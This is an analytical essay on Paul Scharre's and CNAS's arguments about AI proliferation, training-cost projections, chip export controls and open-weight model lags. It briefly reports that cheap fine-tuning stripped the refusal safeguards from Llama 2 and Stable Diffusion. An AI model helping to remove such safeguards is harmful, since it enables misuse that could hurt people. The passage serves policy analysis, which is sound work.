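# Paul Scharre and CNAS on AI proliferation, computing costs and the balance of power

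## Paul Scharre's argument before 2024: "Army of None" and "Four Battlegrounds"

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst who writes about military technology and artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has argued that the cost of training the most advanced AI systems is rising each year, while the cost of matching what such systems could do a few years earlier is falling. If he is right, a handful of rich companies and states will hold the best AI at any given moment, and many others will get the same abilities somewhat later. The argument grew out of two earlier books that are hard to reconcile: *Army of None* (2018), about weapons that find and attack targets on their own, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), about the competition between states over AI.

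Scharre served in the U.S. Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and did several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told TIME in 2023 that his interest in robots dates from 2007, when his unit found a roadside bomb in Iraq and the disposal team sent a small robot to defuse it. He then took a civilian post at the Pentagon and led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. After leaving the Pentagon in 2013, he joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In April 2021 CNAS made him director of studies, in charge of its research agenda and publications. He is now its executive vice president.

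CNAS is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007. It takes no institutional positions, so the argument is Scharre's own. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a large program on risks from advanced AI, funded his *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), in which he worked out the computing costs.

### What it takes to train a model

Most current AI comes from machine learning. Programmers write an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model captures the patterns in example data, rather than writing out rules for the task themselves. After this process, called training, the model can label new images or produce new text. Training needs data, chips and algorithms, and improving any of them can yield a better model.

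Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It depends on the number and type of chips, how fully the developer uses them, and for how long. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. Compute matters because a model's error on test data falls smoothly as the model, the dataset and the compute grow, even without new scientific ideas. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Developers who wanted better models therefore bought more chips. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Scharre cites leaked figures of roughly 25,000 chips and 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. GPT-4 was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

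Once training ends, the model is a file. Its developer can keep the file on company servers and sell access, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot take back a published model. Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Scharre recounts that 19 hours of further training, at little cost, produced an "uncensored" version that anyone could download.

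Proliferation is the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before. With AI, a newcomer can train a model or get a copy of one that somebody else trained. Much of the disagreement between Scharre's two books arises because he was considering a different one of these routes in each.

### "Army of None": weapons from free software

In *Army of None*, Scharre counted more than ninety countries with drones. Sixteen had armed drones, and at least a dozen more were openly trying to develop them. In a May 2018 Carnegie Council talk, also titled *Army of None*, he added that most of the armed drones came from China and that the Islamic State had built its own crude ones for attacks in Iraq and Syria. In March 2020, on the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre*, he put the number of countries with some kind of drone or military robot at more than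 one hundred.

People steered nearly all of these machines by remote control. Scharre wanted to know how hard it would be for an amateur to remove the human operator. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that searches for targets, decides to engage them and engages them, so it must be able to move through an unfamiliar place, recognize the right target and use force. Force was easy to add, as a Connecticut teenager had shown in 2015 by mounting a handgun on a homemade drone. Investigators found that he had broken no law. Autonomous movement was nearly achievable too. A small quadcopter costing less than $500 could follow a moving object and avoid obstacles outdoors, and Shield AI, a start-up with a military grant, showed Scharre a drone exploring a house without a map.

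That left recognition. Scharre watched engineers, who asked him not to name them, send out a drone that found a crashed helicopter by itself. One of them had taken a neural network that could already recognize objects, removed its top few layers and retrained it to spot helicopters. It ran on a laptop, and would have run on a $40 computer the size of a credit card. The original network came from the internet, so Scharre, whose only programming experience was one semester in college, searched there himself. The first network he found, Inception-v3, sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, none of which covered people. After ten more seconds he found networks that could detect human faces. He wrote that the software "could be copied practically for free" and that "trying to contain software would be pointless."

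This is good evidence that the ingredients of an autonomous weapon are available, but weaker evidence that people can build one, since nobody in the chapter does. The helicopter group did not think its error rate was low enough for military use, and a student Scharre met at a selective science high school near his home had trained a network to play tic-tac-toe. The school's robot tour guide is more telling, because it once took a class two years to build and later took nine weeks with better open-source parts. Scharre claimed only that the know-how was available and that a terrorist would still need some engineering and time.

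The implications for arms control are less bleak than the line about containment suggests. Scharre did argue that a ban would be extremely hard to enforce if people could build the weapons in a garage. In the Carnegie Council talk, he also complained that diplomacy was slow, with diplomats at the United Nations having spent about five weeks in total on the subject in five years. Treaties also become outdated. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1980s agreement to limit the spread of missiles, classes drones as missiles because the drones of that decade made only one-way flights. Its members still have to work with that definition, although drones have since developed into aircraft.

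But the closing chapters of *Army of None* distinguish banning a weapon from controlling the technology behind it. American civilians can buy expanding bullets, yet armies have mostly refrained from using them in war. This restraint depends on the interests of states, so it can work between governments but does not stop a terrorist from building a weapon in a garage.

Scharre expected autonomous weapons to favor advanced militaries at first and weaker ones later, because a radio link that survives jamming is harder to build than a weapon that finds targets without one. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said autonomous weapons could also shift power within countries. Dictators have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on their fellow citizens, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.

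### "Four Battlegrounds": chips and the institutions that use them

In *Four Battlegrounds* Scharre moved from weapons to national power. He explained in a July 2024 Carnegie Council interview that his starting point was the Industrial Revolution, when coal and steel became measures of a country's strength, and that oil later became something countries would fight over. He looked for the equivalents for AI and settled on data, compute, talent and institutions.

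Scharre disputes the common assumption that China's large population gives it a decisive advantage in data. According to Siddarth's (2023) summary of the book in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, Scharre argues that the quality of data matters more than the quantity, and that China restricts data collection by companies more tightly than the United States does. He also thinks America attracts the best people and then obstructs them with its immigration rules.

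Compute is easier to control than software because it is physical. A program can be copied endlessly and shared over the internet, but each additional advanced chip must be manufactured, sold and shipped, and very few firms can manufacture one. Siddarth gives the book's main examples: the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of chips designed by other firms, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. American firms are strong in design software and other manufacturing equipment. A few governments acting together can therefore deny a rival both the chips and the tools for making them, and Scharre recommends that they keep China dependent on foreign chips in this way.

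Yet he does not treat chips as the most important of the four. CNAS's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the center's summary of the book, calls institutions "maybe the most critical". The Carnegie Council interview suggests why. In 1960 the U.S. Defense Department accounted for 36 percent of the world's research and development spending and could steer technology toward what it needed. Its share is now about 3 percent. Private companies build AI, so the Pentagon has to import it from them, and China's armed forces can import much of the same commercial technology. The advantage therefore goes to whichever military puts it to use sooner.

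The American record here worried him. By the best independent estimates he knew of in 2024, the U.S. military spent about 1 percent of its budget on AI. He gave a clearer example in a 2018 Carnegie Council talk. The Navy's experimental X-47B was the first drone to land itself on an aircraft carrier and the first to refuel in the air autonomously, and it might have led to a stealth combat drone. According to Scharre, the Navy retired it because naval aviators did not want it, and went on to develop a robotic tanker for a job no pilot was keen to do.

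The importance of using a technology well, relative to having it first, depends on how long the leader's advantage lasts and how much it is worth. If rivals catch up within a couple of years and the technology changes little in the meantime, the side with better institutions should win. If each new generation of AI is far stronger than the last, even a short lead could be decisive. A *Book review* on the forum site GreaterWrong criticizes Scharre on this point. The reviewer finds him unwilling to extrapolate from recent progress to AI that replaces people in jobs it cannot yet do, and thinks that beyond about five years, advances in the basic technology will matter more than how militaries adopt today's. The reviewer also describes a case the book leaves out, in which large countries insist on rebuilding AI systems from scratch for security reasons and are overtaken by a small country that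 skips this precaution. That seems a fair criticism of a book about the balance of power, though Scharre did worry about the technology itself. In the same year he told TIME, "I don't know why more people aren't worried."

Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in governing technology, makes a more damaging criticism. Scharre calls on democracies to offer a positive agenda for governing AI but, in her judgment, does not supply one. In particular, he does not say what societies should do when a few private corporations control the most advanced models. She is right, and the omission stems from the book's basic design. Scharre compares the four resources country by country, but companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, and his own account of the Pentagon's troubles shows that a state cannot automatically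 use what its companies hold.

Siddarth's complaint applies only partly to Scharre's later work. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, he warns that rising costs are pushing frontier research toward an oligopoly, and he asks governments to build a regulatory framework before harms appear. But he worries about the oligopoly mostly because academics and start-ups cannot afford to train the best models, which leaves a smaller and less varied group of researchers able to study them. He does not address Siddarth's question about what say citizens have over the companies.

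### Where the two books conflict

Taken at its word, *Army of None* implies that trying to contain AI is futile, while *Four Battlegrounds* implies that it can be contained through the chip supply chain. Part of this conflict arises because the books are about different kinds of AI. The helicopter-finding network fit on a laptop, whereas training GPT-4 took about 25,000 advanced chips, which no hobbyist has.

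The rest comes from the difference between training a model and copying one. The amateurs of 2018 used models that Google and others had already paid to train and had given away. Chip controls raise a rival's training costs but barely affect copying, since a downloaded model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train. Scharre concedes in 2024 that Chinese laboratories have no need to train a state-of-the-art model if they can download one, which in his words negates the effectiveness of the chip controls.

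Control of compute gives a state leverage over its rivals only if the owners of frontier models prevent copying and training an equivalent model still requires more chips than those rivals can get. The second condition becomes harder to meet every year, as chips improve and better algorithms need less compute for the same result. In 2024, Scharre set out to estimate how fast this is happening.

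## How the 2024 report calculates rising and falling training costs

Scharre measured none of these trends himself. He took growth rates from other researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models, and worked out what would follow if the trends continued. The calculation needs three rates and a starting point:

- The training compute of the largest models doubles every 7.0 months (95 percent interval 5.7 to 8.6).
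- The price-performance of AI chips, meaning how much calculation they deliver per dollar, doubles every 25.2 months (about 19 to 35).
- The algorithmic efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months (5.3 to 13). After 8.4 months, in other words, half the compute gives the same performance.
- GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and its final training run cost about $50 million.

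The $50 million covers only the run that produced the finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of $100 million, which may include earlier experiments. Scharre points out that doubling the starting cost only doubles every later figure, while an error in a growth rate compounds. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as the trend for large models would have suggested, so his projections describe the most expensive model of each year, not a typical one.

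### Frontier costs double, fixed-capability costs halve

Developers rarely publish what they spend, so Scharre had to infer how fast frontier costs rise. The compute in a training run equals the developer's spending multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. If compute doubles every 7.0 months and better chips supply one doubling every 25.2 months, extra spending must supply the rest:

1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 0.103 doublings a month, or one doubling every 9.7 months.

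That is growth of about 2.4 times a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds the same rate using a different method, estimating hardware, energy and staff costs for individual models since 2016.

The cost of a fixed capability moves the other way. Better algorithms and better chips both reduce it, so here the two rates add:

1/8.4 + 1/25.2 ≈ 0.159 halvings a month, or one halving every 6.3 months.

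Better algorithms account for three quarters of this decline and better chips for one quarter. At these rates, a model equivalent to GPT-4 costs $50 million to train in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Over five years the cost falls by a factor of about 740, which Scharre rounds to 1,000.

The rounding matters little compared with the uncertainty in the algorithmic rate. If chips improve at their central rate, the interval of 5.3 to 13 months gives a five-year factor of about 130 to 13,000. The underlying estimate may be even more uncertain, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months.

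### How long a lead lasts

Scharre works through examples, but his rates imply a general formula. Suppose a frontier model costs C to train when it first appears, and another developer can afford only B. That developer can match the model after roughly

6.3 × log2(C/B) months,

where log2(C/B) is the number of times C must halve to reach B. This formula and the waiting times below are calculations from Scharre's rates, not figures he published. Take the $1.5 billion model that he projects for 2026 and a developer with $30 million. The ratio is 50, which is about 5.6 halvings, so the wait is 36 months. Scharre's own figure agrees: an equivalent model costs $30 million by 2029.

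But C keeps rising. The same $30 million developer waits about 5 months to match the 2022 frontier model, 20 months for the 2024 model, 36 months for the 2026 model and 52 months for the $9 billion 2028 model. The developer's effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) doubles every 6.3 months, while the frontier's doubles every 3.8 months. Each year the developer therefore makes about seven months' worth of frontier progress and falls another five months behind.

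Scharre's claim that frontier AI is heading for an oligopoly is therefore compatible with his claim that capabilities spread quickly. A poorer developer can avoid falling further behind the frontier only if it increases its budget as fast as the leaders do, by a factor of 2.4 each year.

The formula counts only computing, so it is less reliable when computing costs are low. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* lists chips and staff as the two largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, each in the tens of millions of dollars. Salaries do not halve every 6.3 months, as the formula assumes computing costs do. A GPT-4 equivalent may need only $250,000 of computing in 2026, but its developer would still have to pay staff who know how to train it.

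### Projections to 2030 and beyond

If growth doesn't slow, projected training costs pass $20 billion in 2029 and reach an implausible $8 trillion in 2036, about a third of the U.S. economy. Scharre assumes that large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff were good enough. For comparison, Meta's capital spending in 2022 was $32 billion, and the Manhattan Project cost over $30 billion in 2022 dollars. He expects that only governments could pay more than that, unless AI earns companies enough to do so.

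He therefore adds scenarios in which these trends slow. In one, the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months every year, a figure he calls arbitrary. In another, chip improvement also slows from 2027 and ends by 2035, based on Epoch researchers' estimate of when transistors will approach the size of a single silicon atom. The table compares the straight-line projection with the scenario that combines both slowdowns.

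| Year | Cost, straight line | Compute relative to GPT-4, straight line | Cost, with brakes | Compute relative to GPT-4, with brakes | Effective compute relative to GPT-4, with brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 10× | $220 million | 9× | 60× |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 380× | $1.2 billion | 100× | 20,000× |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 13,000× | $4.3 billion | 900× | 3 million× |
| 2036 | $8 trillion | 17 million× | $30 billion | 10,000× | 10 billion× |

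Scharre's best-known result projects that training runs will use 1,000 times GPT-4's compute and one million times its effective compute by about 2030. This already allows for slower growth in spending and stalling chip improvements. The factor of one million is 1,000 from compute multiplied by 1,000 from algorithms, whose efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and so grows 1,000-fold in seven years. By 2036, algorithms contribute a factor of one million and compute only 10,000.

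The CNAS press release (2024) announced models "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030," which is misleading because the figure refers to effective compute, an input to training rather than a measure of ability. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the avoidable part of a small language model's error falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.09. If that relationship held at larger scales, a million times the compute would cut the avoidable error to a little over a quarter of its original level. The projection is still dramatic, since modest drops in error have brought surprising new abilities before, but Scharre makes no prediction about what such a system could do.

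Earlier forecasts of training costs give reason for caution. Scharre recounts that in 2018 Ryan Carey, extrapolating a 3.5-month doubling time for compute, expected training runs to reach a private spending limit of about $20 billion by 2021 or 2022. But the doubling time lengthened, and GPT-4 cost $50 million to train.

### What the projections leave out

Language datasets were doubling every 16.4 months, far more slowly than compute, and by one estimate Scharre cites, high-quality text would run out before 2026. He doesn't model a data limit because companies can collect other kinds of data or generate new data. He also leaves out the difficulty of making tens of thousands of chips work together and the shortage of engineers who can do it, which he suspects may constrain leading laboratories more than money does. All of these limits would slow progress at the frontier, while AI that speeds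 up AI research, which he also leaves out, would accelerate it.

Scharre mentions that better prompting or step-by-step reasoning can improve a finished model, but his effective compute counts only the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it. This omission has aged worst because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since become a major source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though they cost much more to run.

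Running costs matter for proliferation because a developer who can afford to train a model may not be able to afford to run it well. But running costs are falling even faster than training costs. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. Scharre's rates imply that the cost of training to a fixed capability drops less than fourfold a year.

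### DeepSeek-V3 and the falling cost

The best-known test came in December 2024, nine months after Scharre published, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with scores comparable to those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. Its technical report gave a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at an assumed rent of $2 each. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with U.S. export rules.

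The DeepSeek-V3 figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as the technical report states, though many people read it as the cost of building the model from nothing. Because it is a rental price for chip time, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Analysts have to separate these costs for any developer. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending likewise separates final training runs from the experimental runs that prepare for them.

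The narrow figure is still the one to compare with Scharre's, because his $50 million for GPT-4 is also the cost of a final training run. He projected that a GPT-4 equivalent would cost $4 million in 2024. DeepSeek spent slightly more and got a better model than GPT-4. One case cannot confirm a rate, but this one is hard to reconcile with the view that he exaggerated how fast costs fall.

### Frontier spending since 2024

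The straight-line projection puts the most expensive training run at about $650 million in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that July, cost about $490 million to train. Epoch AI got the same result whether it used the rental price of the chips or their depreciation plus electricity. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with the 7 × 10^26 that Scharre's rates imply.

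The figures for 2026 are less clear. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although Scharre's rates imply a run about five times larger by then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg plots Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is closer to Scharre's slower-spending scenario than to his straight-line projection.

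Yet Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that frontier compute had grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5-fold, compared with the 3.3-fold and 2.4-fold rates Scharre used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives 5-fold growth in compute. A growth rate fitted over six years can stay high even if no model sets a new record for a year. Developers may also have trained larger models without disclosing it, or moved their compute into experiments and into running models, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. If the 3.5-fold rate is right, the cost of training a frontier model doubles in under seven months instead of 9.7, and a developer on a fixed budget falls behind faster than Scharre calculated.

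### Does algorithmic progress reach small developers?

Scharre attributes proliferation mostly to better algorithms, but their rate of progress is the hardest input to measure. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to capability scores that combine many benchmarks. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, its central estimate is a 9-fold gain a year, with a range from 3 to 40. Scharre's figure, a doubling every 8.4 months, is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain a year.

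Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the individual inventions behind the gain in algorithmic efficiency. They started from an estimate, from the same research as Scharre's rate, that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed modern components from a small language model, measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error, and added published estimates for components they could not test. At small scale, the combined gain from these components was less than 100-fold.

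Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers compared LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, with Transformers, which replaced them and underlie today's language models, by training both at a range of sizes. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The researchers extended these trends to the compute used for notable models in 2023 and included the other improvements, which gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

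The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, while the leaked figure for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. Even if the slower rate is correct, it changes Scharre's waiting times only moderately. The table applies each rate to the $30 million developer and the $1.5 billion model, with chips improving as Scharre assumed.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain per year | Cost of a fixed capability halves every | Wait to match the model |
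|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | 2.7× (1.9 to 4.8) | 6.3 months (4.4 to 8.6) | 36 months (25 to 48) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 7.8 months | 44 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× (3 to 40) | 3.3 months (2.1 to 5.8) | 19 months (12 to 33) |

The two big changes were one-time events, which is a harder problem for Scharre. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so nobody can make a GPT-4 equivalent cheaper by switching to one. Gundlach and colleagues show that efficiency gains depend heavily on the baseline. For a series of growing models with one particular improvement, efficiency can rise 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs while the advantage over ordinary Transformers doesn't grow. A historical average that includes the switch is therefore a weak basis for forecasting the price of matching GPT-4. Later developments, including DeepSeek-V3, are better support for Scharre's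 rate.

Scale dependence also undermines the scenario in which chips and spending slow down while algorithms keep improving every 8.4 months. If new algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, algorithmic progress should slow as compute does. Scharre raised this possibility himself, along with the opposite one, that researchers short of compute would put more effort into algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding of Gundlach and colleagues but offers an explanation that would support Scharre's scenario. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up, and if compute had stayed flat, they might have looked for and found other kinds.

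Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with the most compute. At 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in under a minute, they estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a decade. This is a disadvantage for a student with a laptop, but it hardly affects the developers Scharre had in mind. At the rates he uses, matching GPT-4 in 2026 takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, some thirty times the compute at which the researchers calculate their 3,360-fold gain, so a company that can pay for such a run counts as a large developer in this comparison.

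## Which actors gain as costs fall

Cheaper training helps every developer, including the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) divides the benefit into two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance because it costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets each developer train a better model on the same budget, and the developer with the biggest budget still gets the best one.

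### The leading companies

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual whose training budgets stay constant. As efficiency improves, the company gains a new ability first, then the firm, then the individual. By then the company has further abilities that the other two lack. The same should hold for dangerous abilities, which gives the largest developers some time to prepare before others catch up.

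Scharre expects the same pattern as long as rich developers keep training larger models. If costs rose so far that only major governments could pay, he thinks only the United States, China and the European Union might remain at the frontier.

The value of a performance lead depends on the task. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Even at the ceiling, an early leader may keep its customers by building its models into products they already use, as Google did with its search engine. In a direct contest such as stock trading or a lawsuit, a small advantage can decide who wins.

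Scharre doubts that a small lead in AI decides much in war. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, which published the conversation that December. He supposed that American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and put the U.S. military at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI. On those figures, a one-year lead at OpenAI gives the armed forces little advantage.

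This argument adds numbers to the one about institutions in *Four Battlegrounds*, and it is in tension with Scharre's support for chip controls. If the controls delay China by two or three years, the U.S. military will benefit only if it adopts AI much faster than it does now. Cyberspace may be an exception, since Scharre expects cyber attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner than armies or navies will.

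The leaders' advantage would grow if they kept their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that algorithmic advances increasingly spread only through leaks, job moves and independent rediscovery. Scharre accepts that secrecy would slow proliferation, and his projections assume that new algorithms remain widely available. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he still thought that no one could gain a lasting advantage from algorithms, because they are too hard to keep secret. Google, Meta and Amazon probably also have a cost advantage because they design their own chips, which their internal teams can use for less than outside customers pay.

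### Rivals without new chips

Scharre's projection for a hardware-restricted actor is mainly about China. He assumes a developer that can buy any number of old chips but none better than those of 2020, when Nvidia released the A100, which the United States has since barred from export to China. (The captions on his charts say 2022, but his figures only work with 2020.) The price-performance of everyone else's chips doubles every 2.1 years, so the restricted developer's cost penalty doubles at the same rate, reaching about tenfold in 2027.

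The developer can still use better algorithms, which gradually cancel the penalty. The table's last column, calculated from Scharre's rates, shows how long it takes before the developer can match a frontier model for the price the leader originally paid.

| Year of frontier model | Cost with the latest chips | Penalty for using 2020 chips | Cost with 2020 chips | Wait to match it at the original price |
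|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | 1.9× | $100 million | 8 months |
| 2024 | $280 million | 3.7× | $1 billion | 16 months |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 7.2× | $11 billion | 24 months |
| 2028 | $9 billion | 14× | $120 billion | 32 months |

The wait grows by four months for each year of the freeze, because algorithms take 8.4 months to offset a doubling that chips produce every 2.1 years. Scharre's conclusion that controls leave a rival only two to three years behind therefore fits models from about 2026 to 2029, and the wait would keep growing after that. The wait also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, ranging from 15 to 37 months for the 2026 model across the interval Scharre gives for that rate.

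A rival with less money than the leaders waits longer, but Scharre's estimate for a developer that cannot buy better chips appears to contain an arithmetic error. He writes that algorithmic progress alone would cut this developer's cost for a 2026-level model from over $10 billion to around $50 million by 2030. But algorithmic progress halves costs every 8.4 months, which over four years cuts them by a factor of about 50, to about $200 million. Reaching $50 million by 2030 takes the 6.3-month rate, which includes gains from better chips. His example for 2028, in which $120 billion falls to $600 million in four years, has the same problem, since the 8.4-month rate gives about $2.3 billion.

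The correction makes the controls look stronger. A restricted developer with $50 million would wait about 5.4 years for a 2026-level model, rather than four. With free access to new chips, it would wait about 2.6 years, so the controls add nearly three years, twice the delay derived from Scharre's published figures.

The projection overstates the cost in some ways and understates it in others. Scharre calls it an upper bound because it assumes perfect enforcement and no progress in China's own chipmaking. But it also assumes that a developer can make up for old chips by buying more of them. He acknowledges that linking so many chips is a serious engineering problem, and that longer training runs slow research because each experiment takes more time.

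### The chip controls in practice

The U.S. Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022. They covered the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar limits on equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the similar H800, which DeepSeek later used. Chinese firms bought about 100,000 of these chips before the department banned them in October 2023, so they had better chips than in the projection.

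In March 2024, Scharre described the remaining gaps in the chip restrictions. Suppliers were reportedly smuggling chips into China on an unknown scale, Chinese companies could legally rent banned chips from cloud providers, and companies might restructure to get around the rules on who could buy. China was also improving its own chip production. In September 2023, Huawei announced a phone whose chip, according to independent experts, was made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC using an advanced process. Scharre thought such chips remained well behind TSMC's and would be hard to make in large quantities.

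The U.S. government then loosened the controls before tightening them again. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to regulate chip exports worldwide that was never enforced. In the 80,000 Hours interview that October, Scharre warned that America would lose its advantage in computing power if it simply sold the chips to China, and said the administration had made moves in that direction. By 2026 Nvidia was shipping Hopper-generation chips to China under U.S. licenses. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter before the company stopped shipments in November.

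Hopper chips first appeared in 2022, so a rival that can buy them faces a hardware freeze two years later than Scharre assumed, which shortens every wait in the table by eight months. A rival that rents the newest chips abroad has no hardware disadvantage on the computing it can rent.

The U.S. government did not act against the renting of computing power until November 2026, more than two and a half years after Scharre wrote about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in restricted countries. Those countries include China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products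 for online shoppers.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The choice of countries suggests that officials take smuggling through third countries seriously, though it doesn't show how many chips reach China that way.

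Enforcement within the United States is also in question. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia was aware of possible failures to comply with the export rules. The Chinese experts in the article accuse Washington of stretching the meaning of national security, and its headline says the pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips. In 2024, Scharre similarly wrote that the controls give foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American components from their factories.

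### How far behind open-weight models are

Scharre gives three early measurements of the time between a breakthrough and an open version of it: 35 months for AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes), 14 months for GPT-3 and seven months for GPT-3.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the open-weight gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

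These figures measure different things, so they don't establish the steady acceleration they seem to show when put in order. Scharre's lags are the times between a named model and the first open model that somebody judged equivalent. Raschka converted scores on a collection of benchmarks into time, and Epoch AI looked at a single field. AlphaFold is a poor comparison for another reason. Pilz and colleagues put its training compute at about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's. Its open version still took more than twice as long to appear as GPT-3's did, so something other than the cost of computing must have held people back.

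The recent figures also understate the gap because they cover only publicly available models. Leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, an open-weight developer that appears to be three months behind is seven months behind.

Even a seven-month lag is far shorter than the hardware-restricted projection, which puts a Chinese developer that spends as much as the leaders but has only 2020 chips about two years behind in 2026. The controls were never as tight as Scharre assumed, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. At the rates he uses, a developer with full access to new chips could stay three months behind the leader on about 70 percent of the leader's budget.

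Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, may account for some of the rest. The developer pays for the questions and the training, but avoids some of the expense of discovering how to produce good answers. Scharre's cost model leaves this out, since it assumes that each developer reaches a capability through its own compute and algorithms. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because the answers are just text.

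Distillation works only when a developer can query the stronger model, so a developer that relies on it will tend to remain behind, and the stronger model's owner can try to detect and block it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from distillation rather than from better algorithms or rented or smuggled chips. But because distillation is possible, the waiting times in Scharre's model are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

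### Small states and armed groups

A small state or an armed group seldom needs to train a large model itself. Scharre points out that as training gets cheaper, someone who can afford it is more likely to give the resulting model away. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, cost $600,000 to train. Researchers quickly disabled its safeguards, as happened with Llama 2. A poor actor's access to models therefore depends on what developers willing to release them can spend, not on its own training budget. It still needs enough computing power to run the model and people who can use the output.

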